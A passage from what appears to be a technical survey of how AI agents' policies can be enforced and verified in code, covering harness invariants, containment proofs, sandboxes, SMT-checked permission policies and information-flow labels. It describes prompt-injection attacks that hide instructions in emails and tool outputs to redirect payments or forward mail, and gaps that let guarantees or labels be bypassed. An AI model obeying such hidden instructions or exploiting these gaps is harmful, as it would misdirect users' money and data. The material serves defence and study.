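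Hong and colleagues could study only policies that someone had already written in verifiable form, so the 74% does not mean that code can enforce three quarters of what people want from agents. The figure also depends on the mix of policies, and rises to 86% (59 of 69) without the medical one. It counts every requirement equally, whether the requirement concerns checked baggage or who may cancel a booking.

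The medical policy deserves particular caution because language models wrote much of it and no medical expert reviewed the result. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis with GPT-5 produced 5,138 more candidates, and the researchers obtained another 38 requirements from a random 4% of these by clustering, merging, sampling again and splitting compound rules. The GPT-5.2 prompt did not mention enforcement, but it asked for verifiable rules, which probably raised the share that code can enforce. The medical policy still had the lowest share of the three. Hong and colleagues built new checks for only 23 of the 34 medical rules they classed as enforceable. One check already existed, and the other ten needed clinical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug, so it is only a prediction that code can enforce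 those ten rules.

They describe their overall share as a conservative lower bound, since other kinds of check may exist. That seems fair for these three policies, but we can infer little from only three about how the share varies across other kinds of work.

### Twelve properties

The table sorts twelve properties, including all six rules for the payments assistant. "After rewording" means code can enforce a similar rule but not the one as written.

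| Property | Can code check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No recipient gets more than 500 dollars in a day | Yes | The harness has the amount, the recipient and the date. |
| After the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing | Yes | One stored flag records the revocation. |
| Only the ticket's owner can cancel it | Yes | The login and the booking record identify both people. |
| No other tool runs before login succeeds | Yes | The login tool returns a definite result. |
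| No personal data goes to a recipient who is not on the approved list | After rewording | Code can look up the list but only estimate what is personal data. It can block all mail to anyone not on the list. |
| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | After rewording | "Eventually" sets no deadline. Code can block a new payment while an earlier one lacks its confirmation. |
| Text in incoming mail never chooses a payee | After rewording | A transfer does not show what prompted it. Code can require a payee whom the user has entered or saved. |
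| The agent offers no compensation unless the customer asks | After rewording | Customers can ask in countless ways. Code can require a particular word or a button press. |
| The agent collects the customer's details before the trip details | After rewording | The steps are conversation. Developers can split them into separate stages with separate tools. |
| A summary is faithful to its source | No | Someone or something has to understand both texts. |
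| The agent keeps a neutral tone | No | Tone depends on wording and context, and readers disagree about it. |
| The assistant acts as the user would want | No | The user's wishes are mostly unrecorded and may not exist until a case comes up. |

A property in the last group can still have checkable parts. For example, spending caps and lists of approved payees rule out some payments the user would not want.

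### What a reworded rule permits and forbids

Let I be the set of traces that the intended rule allows and S the set that its substitute allows. The substitute wrongly permits traces in S but not in I, and wrongly forbids those in I but not in S. If S lies entirely within I, enforcing the substitute also guarantees the intended rule, but blocks some useful work. For the rule on personal data, blocking all mail to anyone not on the approved list is a substitute of this kind. If I lies entirely within S, the substitute never blocks legitimate work but catches only some violations.

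Much of the airline compensation policy in *τ²-Bench* is easy to check. The customer must be a silver or gold member, have travel insurance, or fly business class, and the certificate for a cancelled flight is worth $100 per passenger. But the policy also forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which is harder to check. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing this rule with one that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's response exactly matches the word "compensation". A looser version would accept the word anywhere in a message.

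| Customer's message | Explicit request? | Message must be exactly "compensation" | Message must contain "compensation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like compensation for the cancellation" | Yes | Block | Allow |
| "Can I have a voucher for the trouble?" | Yes | Block | Block |
| "Quiero una indemnización" | Yes | Block | Block |
| "I don't want compensation, just a seat" | No | Block | Allow |

Hong and colleagues call their substitute weaker than the original, but it is also stricter, since it denies certificates to three customers in the table who did ask. Few people would send the single word unless the agent told them to, and telling them would be the proactive offer the policy forbids. Neither version prevents such an offer, because the gate controls the tool that issues certificates, not the agent's text. An agent could promise a certificate to a customer who never mentioned one, and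 the gate could then block it.

A button labelled "Request compensation" would be a better substitute. Pressing it would create a record that code can check, whatever language the customer uses, and customers could find the button without the agent's help. The agent could still bring up compensation first, so the developer would have to control its wording separately or accept some unprompted offers.

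Yu and colleagues found similar gaps when they used a language model to turn written policies into coded rules. The airline policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights, so the coded rule blocked the flight-update tool for every basic economy booking. But the policy lets these customers upgrade their cabin, which uses the same tool, so the rule wrongly blocked upgrades too. A rule for a banking policy required the user to have requested each change. For changes other than payments, the code mostly looks for a verb such as "update" in the user's messages, so a request for one change can count as a request for another.

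The substitute for the rule about who chooses a payee allows payments to anyone whom the user has named or who appears in the transaction history. It blocks payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appears only in the bill, and it can allow an unwanted payment to a familiar payee. In a set of workplace chat tasks, a similar restriction to people, channels and links that the user had named interfered far more with legitimate work. With no attack present, the agent's success rate fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because ordinary tasks there often involve reading a message to find out whom to contact or which link to open.

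Developers also have to decide what a rule means before they can encode it. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and obtain a "yes" before making it. Yu and colleagues could check for the "yes" but not for the list. They also had to decide whether one "yes" can cover several changes. In recordings of the same agent working without a gate, 66.3% of its changes to bookings broke the policy if each change needed its own approval, and 36.8% did if one approval could cover a batch. The kind of user confirmation Hong and colleagues describe would avoid part of this problem, because code, rather than the agent, would display the details.

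Sometimes a policy seems clear but may not say what its writer intended. The airline policy allows compensation for a delay if the customer complains and wants to change or cancel the booking. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2026) treats this last condition as a drafting mistake and assumes that the airline meant to compensate anyone affected. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) considers the clause open to more than one reasonable reading. In two tasks that depend on this clause, three models gave the benchmark's expected answer in only 1 of 24 runs. The models' reading looks like the natural one, since the policy plainly requires a change or cancellation. The evidence that the airline meant to compensate everyone affected is the benchmark's expected answers, and there is no real airline to ask.

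*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that a translation into code is correct if the written and coded rules permit and refuse the same actions in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly when the written rule is ambiguous, but developers can test for mistakes. Yu and colleagues run their coded rules over recordings of successful work and count the actions that the rules would have refused. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has a language model write checks for the airline policy, then shows it up to 16 recorded actions that the checks flagged and lets it revise the code once. On tasks not used in this process, the revision cut false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct actions. Both tests mainly reveal what the coded rules wrongly forbid. To find what they wrongly permit, a developer needs examples of violations or a second, independently written set of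 rules.

### Why a fixed task makes more rules checkable

All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the whole agent test domain-specific agents, and none of the 55 general-purpose benchmarks has such rules. Part of the reason is that a gate can read the facts it needs from a call to a narrow tool. For example, a call to `transfer(to, amount)` includes the amount. An agent that operates a web browser with a mouse might instead propose a click at a certain position, and whether that click pays 40 dollars or 4,000 depends on the page. With a command line, an agent can delete the same file in many ways, so a rule against deleting it has to cover them all.

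Developers can sometimes change an agent's tools so that rules can be checked. MedAgentBench originally gave its agent two generic tools for sending requests to the records system. Hong and colleagues replaced them with eight, one for each type of request, and added inputs to six of these to supply the information their checks needed.

Developers can also write rules in advance when an agent's tasks are fixed. An airline agent never has a good reason to cancel a flight that has already flown, so a rule can always forbid it. For a general-purpose agent, deleting a folder may be what the user wants in one task and a serious mistake in another, so the rule has to refer to the task. A language model could write new rules for each task, but then the protection depends on that model's judgement. Users could write the rules themselves, but few would want to draft a precise policy before every request.

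Of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks, 20 have no checkable rules that apply to the whole agent, so a narrow task does not guarantee such rules. Policies for narrow tasks also differ in complexity. Cao compared the airline policy with a retail policy from the same benchmark. Retail operations depend mainly on whether an order is pending or delivered, and the retail tools contain 32 checks. Cao found two ambiguities in the retail policy, but neither affected any of the 114 tasks because the tools blocked the actions in question. The airline tools contain 18 checks, and the airline policy had 15 ambiguities, which affected 7 of 50 tasks. Cao suggests that complex policies are harder to build into tools, but acknowledges that a comparison of two domains cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of missing checks.

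The missing airline checks seem to be at least partly a choice by the benchmark's designers. The original *τ-bench* (2024) warned that its software "does not check" whether a booking qualifies for cancellation and left this to the agent. Yet most of the conditions depend on facts in the records (the time of booking, the cabin, the insurance and whether the airline cancelled the flight), and Yu and colleagues wrote a check for them. Code cannot verify the one exception, the customer's reason for cancelling, which determines whether the insurance applies. It can only record what the customer claims, such as being ill.

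## Guarantees that hold whatever the model outputs

Even when code can check a rule, someone has to establish that the harness applies the check correctly every time. A proof can establish this without analysing the model, by covering anything the model might propose.

### The model as an arbitrary source of actions

Moon and Varshney represent the AI model as a procedure with a declared return type and an empty body. This technique, known as *havoc*, is a standard way for program verifiers to express an arbitrary value. The verifier has no information about the result except its type, so a proof succeeds only if it works for every value of that type.

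The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. A real model would hardly ever propose the same forbidden payment 10,000 times in a row, but the proof covers that case too. The proof doesn't need probabilities even if the model chooses its words at random, because each run produces one sequence of actions and the proof covers every sequence. A developer can also change the prompt or switch to a more capable model without redoing the proof, as long as the tools and the harness stay the same.

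*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) makes the same assumption about skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The scripts are ordinary programs, so an analyser can list everything they might do. Metere treats the model as an adversary that can send any tool call the interface accepts, and does not analyse it.

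Another approach is to estimate how the agent behaves. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes ProbGuard, which represents an agent's runs as a Markov chain that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Conclusions from such a chain hold only while the agent behaves as it did when the probabilities were estimated, and a new model or a hostile email could change its behaviour.

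### An invariant for a small agent

Suppose an agent that summarises files can propose `read(path)` or `call(tool)`. The harness has to enforce three rules: the agent reads only files inside the folder `/work`, calls only tools on an approved list, and takes at most N steps.

The harness stores the paths read so far, the tools called so far and the number of steps, k. The invariant is that

every stored path is inside /work, every stored tool is on the list, and k ≤ N.

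At the start, both lists are empty and k is 0, so the invariant is true. Suppose it is true at some later point and the model proposes an arbitrary action.

| Proposed action | The harness checks that | If so | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read(path)` | k < N and the path is inside `/work` | It reads the file, stores the path and adds 1 to k | Nothing changes |
| `call(tool)` | k < N and the tool is on the list | It runs the tool, stores its name and adds 1 to k | Nothing changes |

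If the check succeeds, the new entry obeys its rule, the older entries still obey theirs, and k + 1 is at most N because k was less than N. If the check fails, the state doesn't change. So every possible step preserves the invariant, and by induction it holds throughout a run of any length. The proof needs one case for each type of action, no matter how many paths and tools the model could name.

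If the harness mistakenly tested k ≤ N instead of k < N, it would allow one more step when k equals N, and k would become N + 1. A verifier would then reject this proof, but tests that never ran the agent up to its limit would miss the error.

Sometimes a rule is true but too weak to prove by induction on its own. Suppose the harness also keeps a log with one entry per step, and the rule is that the log never exceeds N entries. The rule alone allows a state in which the log has N entries and k is 0. Because the harness tests k rather than the length of the log, it would allow another step from that state, which would break the rule. The agent can never reach that state, but the proof has to show this. The usual solution is to add "the log has exactly k entries" to the invariant. Each step preserves this clause because it increases both numbers by one. Moon and Varshney needed a clause of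 this kind in their proof.

For short runs, a computer can check every possible sequence of tool calls instead. Metere reduces each call to the kind of access it requests, such as network access or reading files. With ten declared kinds and one symbol for everything else, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight calls. These are few enough to check exhaustively, but the result does not cover longer runs.

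### Containment verification

An agent framework contains much more detail than the small example, including message formats, logs and error handling. Moon and Varshney's method, which they call containment verification, therefore uses two descriptions of the harness. The abstract one states as simply as possible what the harness may do, and the concrete one follows how the actual program operates. They prove that the abstract version is safe, then that the concrete version never does anything the abstract version does not allow.

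Both descriptions are *transition systems*, which consist of a set of states, a starting state, a set A of actions, a set of boundary events and a list of possible steps. In each step, an action a in state s produces an event e and leads to a new state s′. The set A is *typed*, meaning it contains only certain forms of action, such as `read(path)`, each with inputs of a fixed kind. A boundary event represents an effect on the outside world. Every state must have at least one response to every action, and a refusal counts as an event with no effect.

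The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true or false for each step. It includes the event e, so it constrains both what the harness does and what it records.

For the agent that summarises files, the abstract system could store only n, the number of completed steps. The concrete system might have no counter and instead keep a detailed log. The proof defines two states as *related* when n equals the number of log entries. It also *matches* events, so that the abstract event "read /work/a.txt" corresponds to the concrete event "opened /work/a.txt and returned 3,120 bytes". Three conditions connect the systems:

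- **R1 (start).** The two starting states are related.
- **R2 (steps).** If two states are related and the concrete system takes a step on some action, the abstract system can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a related state.
- **R3 (safety).** If the abstract step in such a pair obeys the abstract policy, the concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

R1 holds in the example because n is 0 and the log is empty. R2 would fail if the concrete system contained a forgotten debugging feature that opened files outside `/work`, because the abstract system has no matching step. If a developer tried to avoid this failure by matching events without comparing their paths, R3 would fail, because a permitted abstract read could correspond to a forbidden concrete one.

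By the soundness theorem, if R1 to R3 hold and the abstract system obeys its policy at every step for every sequence of actions in A, then the concrete system obeys its own policy at every step, whatever chooses the actions. The chooser can be any function from the history so far to a next action, so the theorem covers a model that behaves well for a hundred steps and then misbehaves.

The proof takes an arbitrary run of the concrete system, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. By R1, the two systems start in related states. If their states are related before action aᵢ, then by R2 the abstract system can take a step on aᵢ that keeps them related. By induction, the abstract system has a complete run with the same actions. The abstract system is safe for every sequence of actions, so each step of this run obeys the abstract policy, and by R3 each concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

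The theorem extends to a deployed agent if every external effect corresponds to one of the concrete events, a condition called complete mediation.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines of code. A developer describes a workflow as a graph, and each node does one piece of work and then selects the connection to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop at their core.

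The verified interface has four types of action, and the policy consists of the three rules in the example above. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Dafny translated the verified program into Python. Of the two workflows, one reads files and the other looks up documents to answer questions. The four runs compared a version in which the model writing the safety property could see the framework's code with one in which it could not. Hiding the code prevents the model from simply describing what the program already does.

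Dafny proved every obligation, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path from one node to the next. Writing the proofs used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) per run, which took much more computation than checking them. In one version, the proof succeeded even though part of the specification for the document workflow was vacuous. Moon and Varshney ran the Python program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

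The result shows that the method works on a real but very small framework. The number of cases grows with the number of action types, which seems manageable for an interface with dozens of tools. Programs that do several things at once are probably harder to handle, since the PocketFlow model does not represent simultaneous operations. The file rule also requires only that the text of each path begin with the text of the permitted folder's path, so if the permitted folder is `/work`, the rule also allows `/work-old/plan.txt`, which is outside that folder.

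### Several agents with one budget

Agents that share a resource can together exceed a shared limit even when each stays within its own. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 budget from which agent A can spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000. Each payment fits the budget, but if the agents act at the same moment without seeing each other's spending, the total is $105,000. The two simultaneous transfers to Dana broke the daily cap in the same way.

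In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, agents cannot change the shared state directly. Each agent sees only the part of the state it needs and sends proposals to a *meta-agent*. The meta-agent decides using a fixed checklist of invariants in ordinary code, not a language model. If A's proposal arrives first, the meta-agent approves it and records 45,000 dollars as spent. It then rejects B's proposal because 45,000 + 60,000 is more than 100,000.

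Sterling's first theorem is that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every reachable state, for any sequence of model responses and tool results. The proof is again by induction, since only the meta-agent changes the state and it approves only changes that preserve the invariants. The second theorem is that each decision adds exactly one entry to the audit log, that the entry for a refusal includes the reason, and that nothing alters an entry afterwards. An auditor can therefore reconstruct the order of decisions and see which invariant blocked a proposal. The log records the agents' proposals and the meta-agent's decisions, but it cannot establish that an approved payment was sensible.

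A version with human supervision sends some rejected proposals to a person, and all activity stops until that person decides. The person may approve a change that breaks an invariant, so the theorem for this version must assume that every human approval preserves the invariants. In the budget example, only the human supervisor could take spending above $100,000.

Agentic Redux covers interactions between agents that the PocketFlow proof does not, but its guarantee is less closely connected to running software. Moon and Varshney state their policy in terms of events at the boundary, while Sterling's invariants concern the recorded state, so another component has to ensure that the recorded spending matches the bank's. Dafny checked the PocketFlow proofs, whereas Sterling used language models to write about 90% of the text containing the Agentic Redux proofs, then checked it by reading and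 caught errors in earlier drafts. A serious mistake in the first theorem seems unlikely because the basic induction is simple, but Sterling still recommends an extra layer of monitoring because real software has bugs.

### What a shell command does to a guarantee

Suppose the developer of the file-summarising agent adds a general `shell(command)` tool to the approved list. This tool runs typed commands, which can start almost any other program on the computer. The proof about the harness still succeeds, because the tool is on the list and each use counts as one step. The rule about reads also still holds for the `read` action, but the agent can now use a shell command to open a file outside `/work` without producing a `read` event.

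Moon and Varshney write that a general shell action "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the guarantee is only as strong as what someone can establish about the shell. Inspecting the text of each command helps little, because a short command can run a long script, and its effects may depend on files and settings that do not appear in the text. A developer can replace the shell with narrow tools, but coding agents need to run programs they have just written, which no fixed list of tools can cover.

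### Checking effects with a sandbox

The operating system can control what a program does without interpreting the command that started it. A program can open a file or a network connection only by making a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can refuse the call. On Linux, a sandbox typically combines *namespaces*, which give a program its own restricted view of files and networks, with *seccomp* filters, which block selected system calls. A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent a separate kernel.

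Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code. The user decides in advance which folders and network addresses commands may use, and commands within these limits no longer need individual approval. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, through ordinary isolation and without a formal proof. This suggests that most of what a coding agent does fits within limits set in advance, though the figure comes from one company and doesn't measure mistakes or damage.

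Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, the built-in file tools, outside tool servers and user-defined scripts called hooks still run directly on the user's computer. Users can restrict these too by running all of Claude Code in an isolated environment. Anthropic also warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and that an agent with write access to the project folder can damage the code there. A proof that the sandbox works perfectly would not remove either risk, because the user's own settings permit both actions.

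*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines isolation with a policy that supports proofs. The system runs each proposed shell command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits every action, the system saves the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both. This resembles the edit automata that hold back a program's actions until the whole sequence is valid.

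The policies are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Policy writers can prove, for example, that a policy never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. Sistla and colleagues also proved that a refused action leaves the monitor's state unchanged. A gate with this property cannot add a transfer to Dana's total if another rule blocked it.

The translation from system calls to abstract actions has no such proof, and the researchers tested it with many generated inputs. They evaluated the system on two sets of coding tasks, with 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless runs in total. Where the system could trace every action, it stopped all the attacks and wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other. These rates exclude runs that involved databases or background services whose activity the system could not follow in detail,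 though it can block access to them entirely. They also exclude attacks that broke no rule about files, networks or privileges.

### Proofs about permissions

A sandbox can correctly enforce a policy that allows more than its author intended. *Policy Prover*, a guide to checking sandbox policies, gives the example of a list of permitted connections that is too broad because one rule accepts a wide range of ports (the numbered channels of a network connection). Such mistakes are easy to miss when many rules interact.

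Mathematical checks of permissions predate AI agents. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, traces the approach to proofs about Amazon Web Services access policies, which control rented servers, user permissions and stored files. Watson applies the approach to OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents in sandboxes under a written policy.

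The method turns the policy into a logical formula. A request r has a program, a host (the computer it contacts), a port and a method. In web traffic, the GET method normally fetches data and POST sends it. Suppose the policy has two rules. Python may send GET requests to `prices.example` on port 443, and the version-control program git may send any request to `code.example`. The policy allows r exactly when this formula is true:

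P(r) = (program = python AND host = prices.example AND port = 443 AND method = GET) OR (program = git AND host = code.example).

The developer wants no POST request to reach any host except `code.example`. A forbidden request satisfies

F(r) = (method = POST AND host ≠ code.example).

A program called a solver then searches for values that make P(r) AND F(r) true. OpenShell's prover uses Z3, a solver that handles numbers and text as well as true-or-false statements. In outline, a solver assumes one alternative is true and works out the consequences. If these contradict each other, it tries another alternative. The Python rule requires the method to be GET, but F requires POST. The git rule requires the host to be `code.example`, but F requires a different host. No alternatives remain, so the solver reports that no request satisfies both P and F.

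Now suppose someone adds a rule for testing that lets any program contact any host on ports 8000 to 8999. The solver might return this request:

| Program | Host | Port | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| python | files.example | 8000 | POST |

The developer can inspect this request, see which rule allows it and correct the rule before an agent uses it. In the code change that added the prover to OpenShell, zredlined (2026) reported that, in a test policy, the prover found both a route for data to leave the sandbox and a way around a restriction on writing.

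A proof that no counterexample exists covers every possible host name and port, including those no test would try. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives this as a reason for adding Z3-based proofs to its policy language. AI agents now write policies too, and an agent may write one that passes the existing tests but fails on other inputs.

However, the answer covers only what the developer asked. A GET request can carry data in its URL, so data may still leave even if no forbidden POST request is possible. The formula must also represent the policy language accurately. If it omits a feature, such as rules that override other rules, the solver may miss a request that the real system would allow. A prover should not return an answer when a policy uses a feature it does not model.

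The same method can compare two policies. To compare a proposed policy N with the old policy P, the solver searches for a request that satisfies N(r) AND NOT P(r). If none exists, the new policy grants no additional access. Restricting git to GET requests would pass this test, while adding the testing ports would fail it and produce an example of the extra access. A reviewer looking for new access could therefore skip the first change and focus on the second. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable comparison as one reason for adopting Cedar, an open policy language.

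Companies are starting to sell related protection for agents. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services product that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance, and formal verification of security properties ninth.

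The policies in this example are stateless, meaning they evaluate each request separately. They can ban all transfers above 500 dollars, but they cannot enforce the daily cap, which depends on earlier transfers. Sistla and colleagues describe both Cedar and OpenShell as relying on stateless lists of permissions. Under such a policy, an agent could copy a confidential file into an ordinary report and then upload the report with the same request that the policy had correctly allowed an hour before. Raman expects Cedar to provide a path to temporal policies, which take the order of events into account.

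## Guarantees about where information may flow

Two of the payments assistant's rules depend on where information came from, which may not be clear from the action alone. The first is that the assistant must not let text in incoming mail determine the payee. The second is that it must not send personal data to unapproved recipients. Read strictly, the second rule also forbids revealing the data indirectly.

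### Comparing runs

Suppose the assistant has read the user's medical file, and an outsider then asks for a meeting. Two versions of the assistant might reply as follows.

| | The file contains a diagnosis | The file contains no diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | "Tuesday works" | "Tuesday works" |
| Version B | "Tuesday works" | "Wednesday works" |

None of these replies contains personal data, but anyone who knows how version B works can infer from the day whether there is a diagnosis. Version A reveals nothing, because its reply would have been the same either way. In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer gave a condition of this kind the name *noninterference*. Write out(s, p) for everything an outsider can observe when the secret data is s and all other inputs are p. Noninterference requires that

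out(s, p) = out(s′, p) for all s, s′ and p.

Language models usually choose their words at random, so for agents the condition compares the probabilities of the possible outputs.

The same condition expresses the rule about payees if s is the contents of incoming mail and out is the list of people the assistant pays. Changing the mail must then never change who gets paid. Taken literally, this is stricter than most users would want, since the assistant could not even withhold a payment because the bill had not arrived.

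Each rule in Ray's theorem about gates is a set of traces, so whether a trace obeys the rule depends on that trace alone. Noninterference is a condition on the whole set of traces that a system can produce, where a trace now also records what the agent reads. Clarkson and Schneider call such a condition a *hyperproperty*, defined formally as a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's traces is a member of it.

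A gate checks only one trace, so it cannot decide noninterference exactly. When the file contains a diagnosis, versions A and B produce the same trace, so the gate must either let version B leak or block version A unnecessarily. The harness could rerun the agent with a different file and compare the replies, but it would have to try every possible file, and two replies can also differ by chance. Some defences do run the agent more than once, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists them among the methods with substantial overhead.

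### Labels that travel with the data

A harness can avoid comparing runs by overestimating influence. It labels each piece of data, assumes the data influences everything computed from it, and blocks actions whose inputs have the wrong label.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if its inputs are trusted. Another allows a message to contain only data that all its recipients may read.

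Under these policies, the replies of versions A and B both carry the medical file's label, because the model had read the file. The gate blocks both, so it prevents the leak but also stops a harmless message.

Labels are an attractive defence against prompt injection because they don't depend on recognising hostile text. Costa and colleagues describe a user who wants project emails summarised and the summary sent to a manager, when one of the emails contains an instruction to forward mail to an outsider. A classifier might miss that instruction, but the email's label depends only on where the email came from, so an attacker cannot change the label by rewording the text.

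The drawback is that labels spread. An ordinary agent keeps everything it has read in one context, so once it reads one untrusted email, all its later proposals are labelled untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

Several designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that plans. They follow the *dual-LLM pattern*, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model chooses the actions, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

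### An invoice from a new payee

Suppose the user writes, "Pay this month's invoice from Hill Street Plumbing", and the assistant has never paid this firm before.

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The user's request | Trusted |
| Text of the invoice | An incoming email | Untrusted |
| Amount, 180 dollars | The quarantined model, from the email | Untrusted |
| Account number | The quarantined model, from the email | Untrusted |
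| Saved account for this supplier | The user's list of payees | None exists yet |

The only account number available is untrusted, so the gate blocks the transfer whether the invoice is genuine or forged. The harness can then ask the user for the account number, and it will label the answer as trusted. That label is justified if the user phoned the firm to get the number, but if the user copied it from the email, the email's sender has in effect chosen the payee.

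Next month, the assistant can look up the saved account under the name in the user's request, and the result is trusted. If the user had instead written "pay whoever has sent an invoice", the name would come from the email. The result would then be untrusted, because the email would determine which saved payee was selected.

The amount still comes from the email. An example policy in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) requires both the recipient and the amount to be free of untrusted influence, so it would block next month's payment too. The rule about payees does not require a trusted amount, so a developer could accept an untrusted one and rely on the daily cap of 500 dollars to limit the damage.

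### CaMeL and the plan written in advance

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted text. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python. For the invoice, the program might find the supplier's latest email, have the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and call the transfer tool. An interpreter runs the program, and the privileged model never receives the extracted values. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that the interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, written in ordinary code, that allows or denies the call.

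*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later formally defined CaMeL's central property, *control-flow integrity*. A *control-flow plan* is a program that determines which tools run, and in what order, from the values that earlier tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. An email can supply a value or affect which of the plan's branches runs, but it cannot add a step. Even with control-flow integrity, the program could still send money to the account number in a forged invoice unless a policy on the transfer tool prevented it.

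CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking is correct, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two gaps in *The LLMbda Calculus*. First, the interpreter can leave a value labelled as public when the value depends on a secret, because it updates labels only for steps that run, and a skipped step can also reveal information. Second, outside the interpreter, CaMeL retries after a blocked attempt without tracking what each block discloses, so small leaks can accumulate.

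AgentDojo, a common test for these defences, has 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) settings. Its attacks hide instructions in the data that tools return. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in completed tasks with CaMeL on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the policies. Garby and colleagues found that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's completion rate in the banking tasks.

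Planning in advance can also reduce task completion on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without data policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures arose because the plan was fixed too early. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, which the agent could not add.

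### FIDES and labels in the planner

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, lets the planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or read its contents. Reading an untrusted variable makes the whole context untrusted, so policies may block later actions. FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no". A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, because one bit leaves little room for hidden instructions.

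Costa and colleagues claim *explicit secrecy*, a weaker property than noninterference. It requires that if the secret data were changed and the agent's exact steps repeated, the public results would stay the same. It does not cover what an observer could learn from which steps the agent took. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid calling any tool that may write public data after calling one that may read secrets. Their analysis also assumes that the model is deterministic.

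The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed without an attack. The means are simple averages of the four settings.

| Setting | No protection | Ordinary planner with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

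Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner subject to the same policies, but scored about 34 points lower than the unprotected agent. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, its advantage over the basic planner rose to 16%. With policy checks off, FIDES was only 6.3% behind the basic planner, so handling variables accounted for little of the loss with o1.

Hidden instructions succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent, 21 times against FIDES without policies and never against FIDES with policies. Hiding untrusted text from the planner in variables is therefore not enough if the planner can open them. These counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, including three that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks on FIDES with policies. The researchers did not count an attack that changed the wording of a text without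 changing the agent's actions or leaking confidential data.

The labels also suited the test unusually well, because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company deploying an agent has no list of the fields that attackers will target.

### The trade-off in 2026

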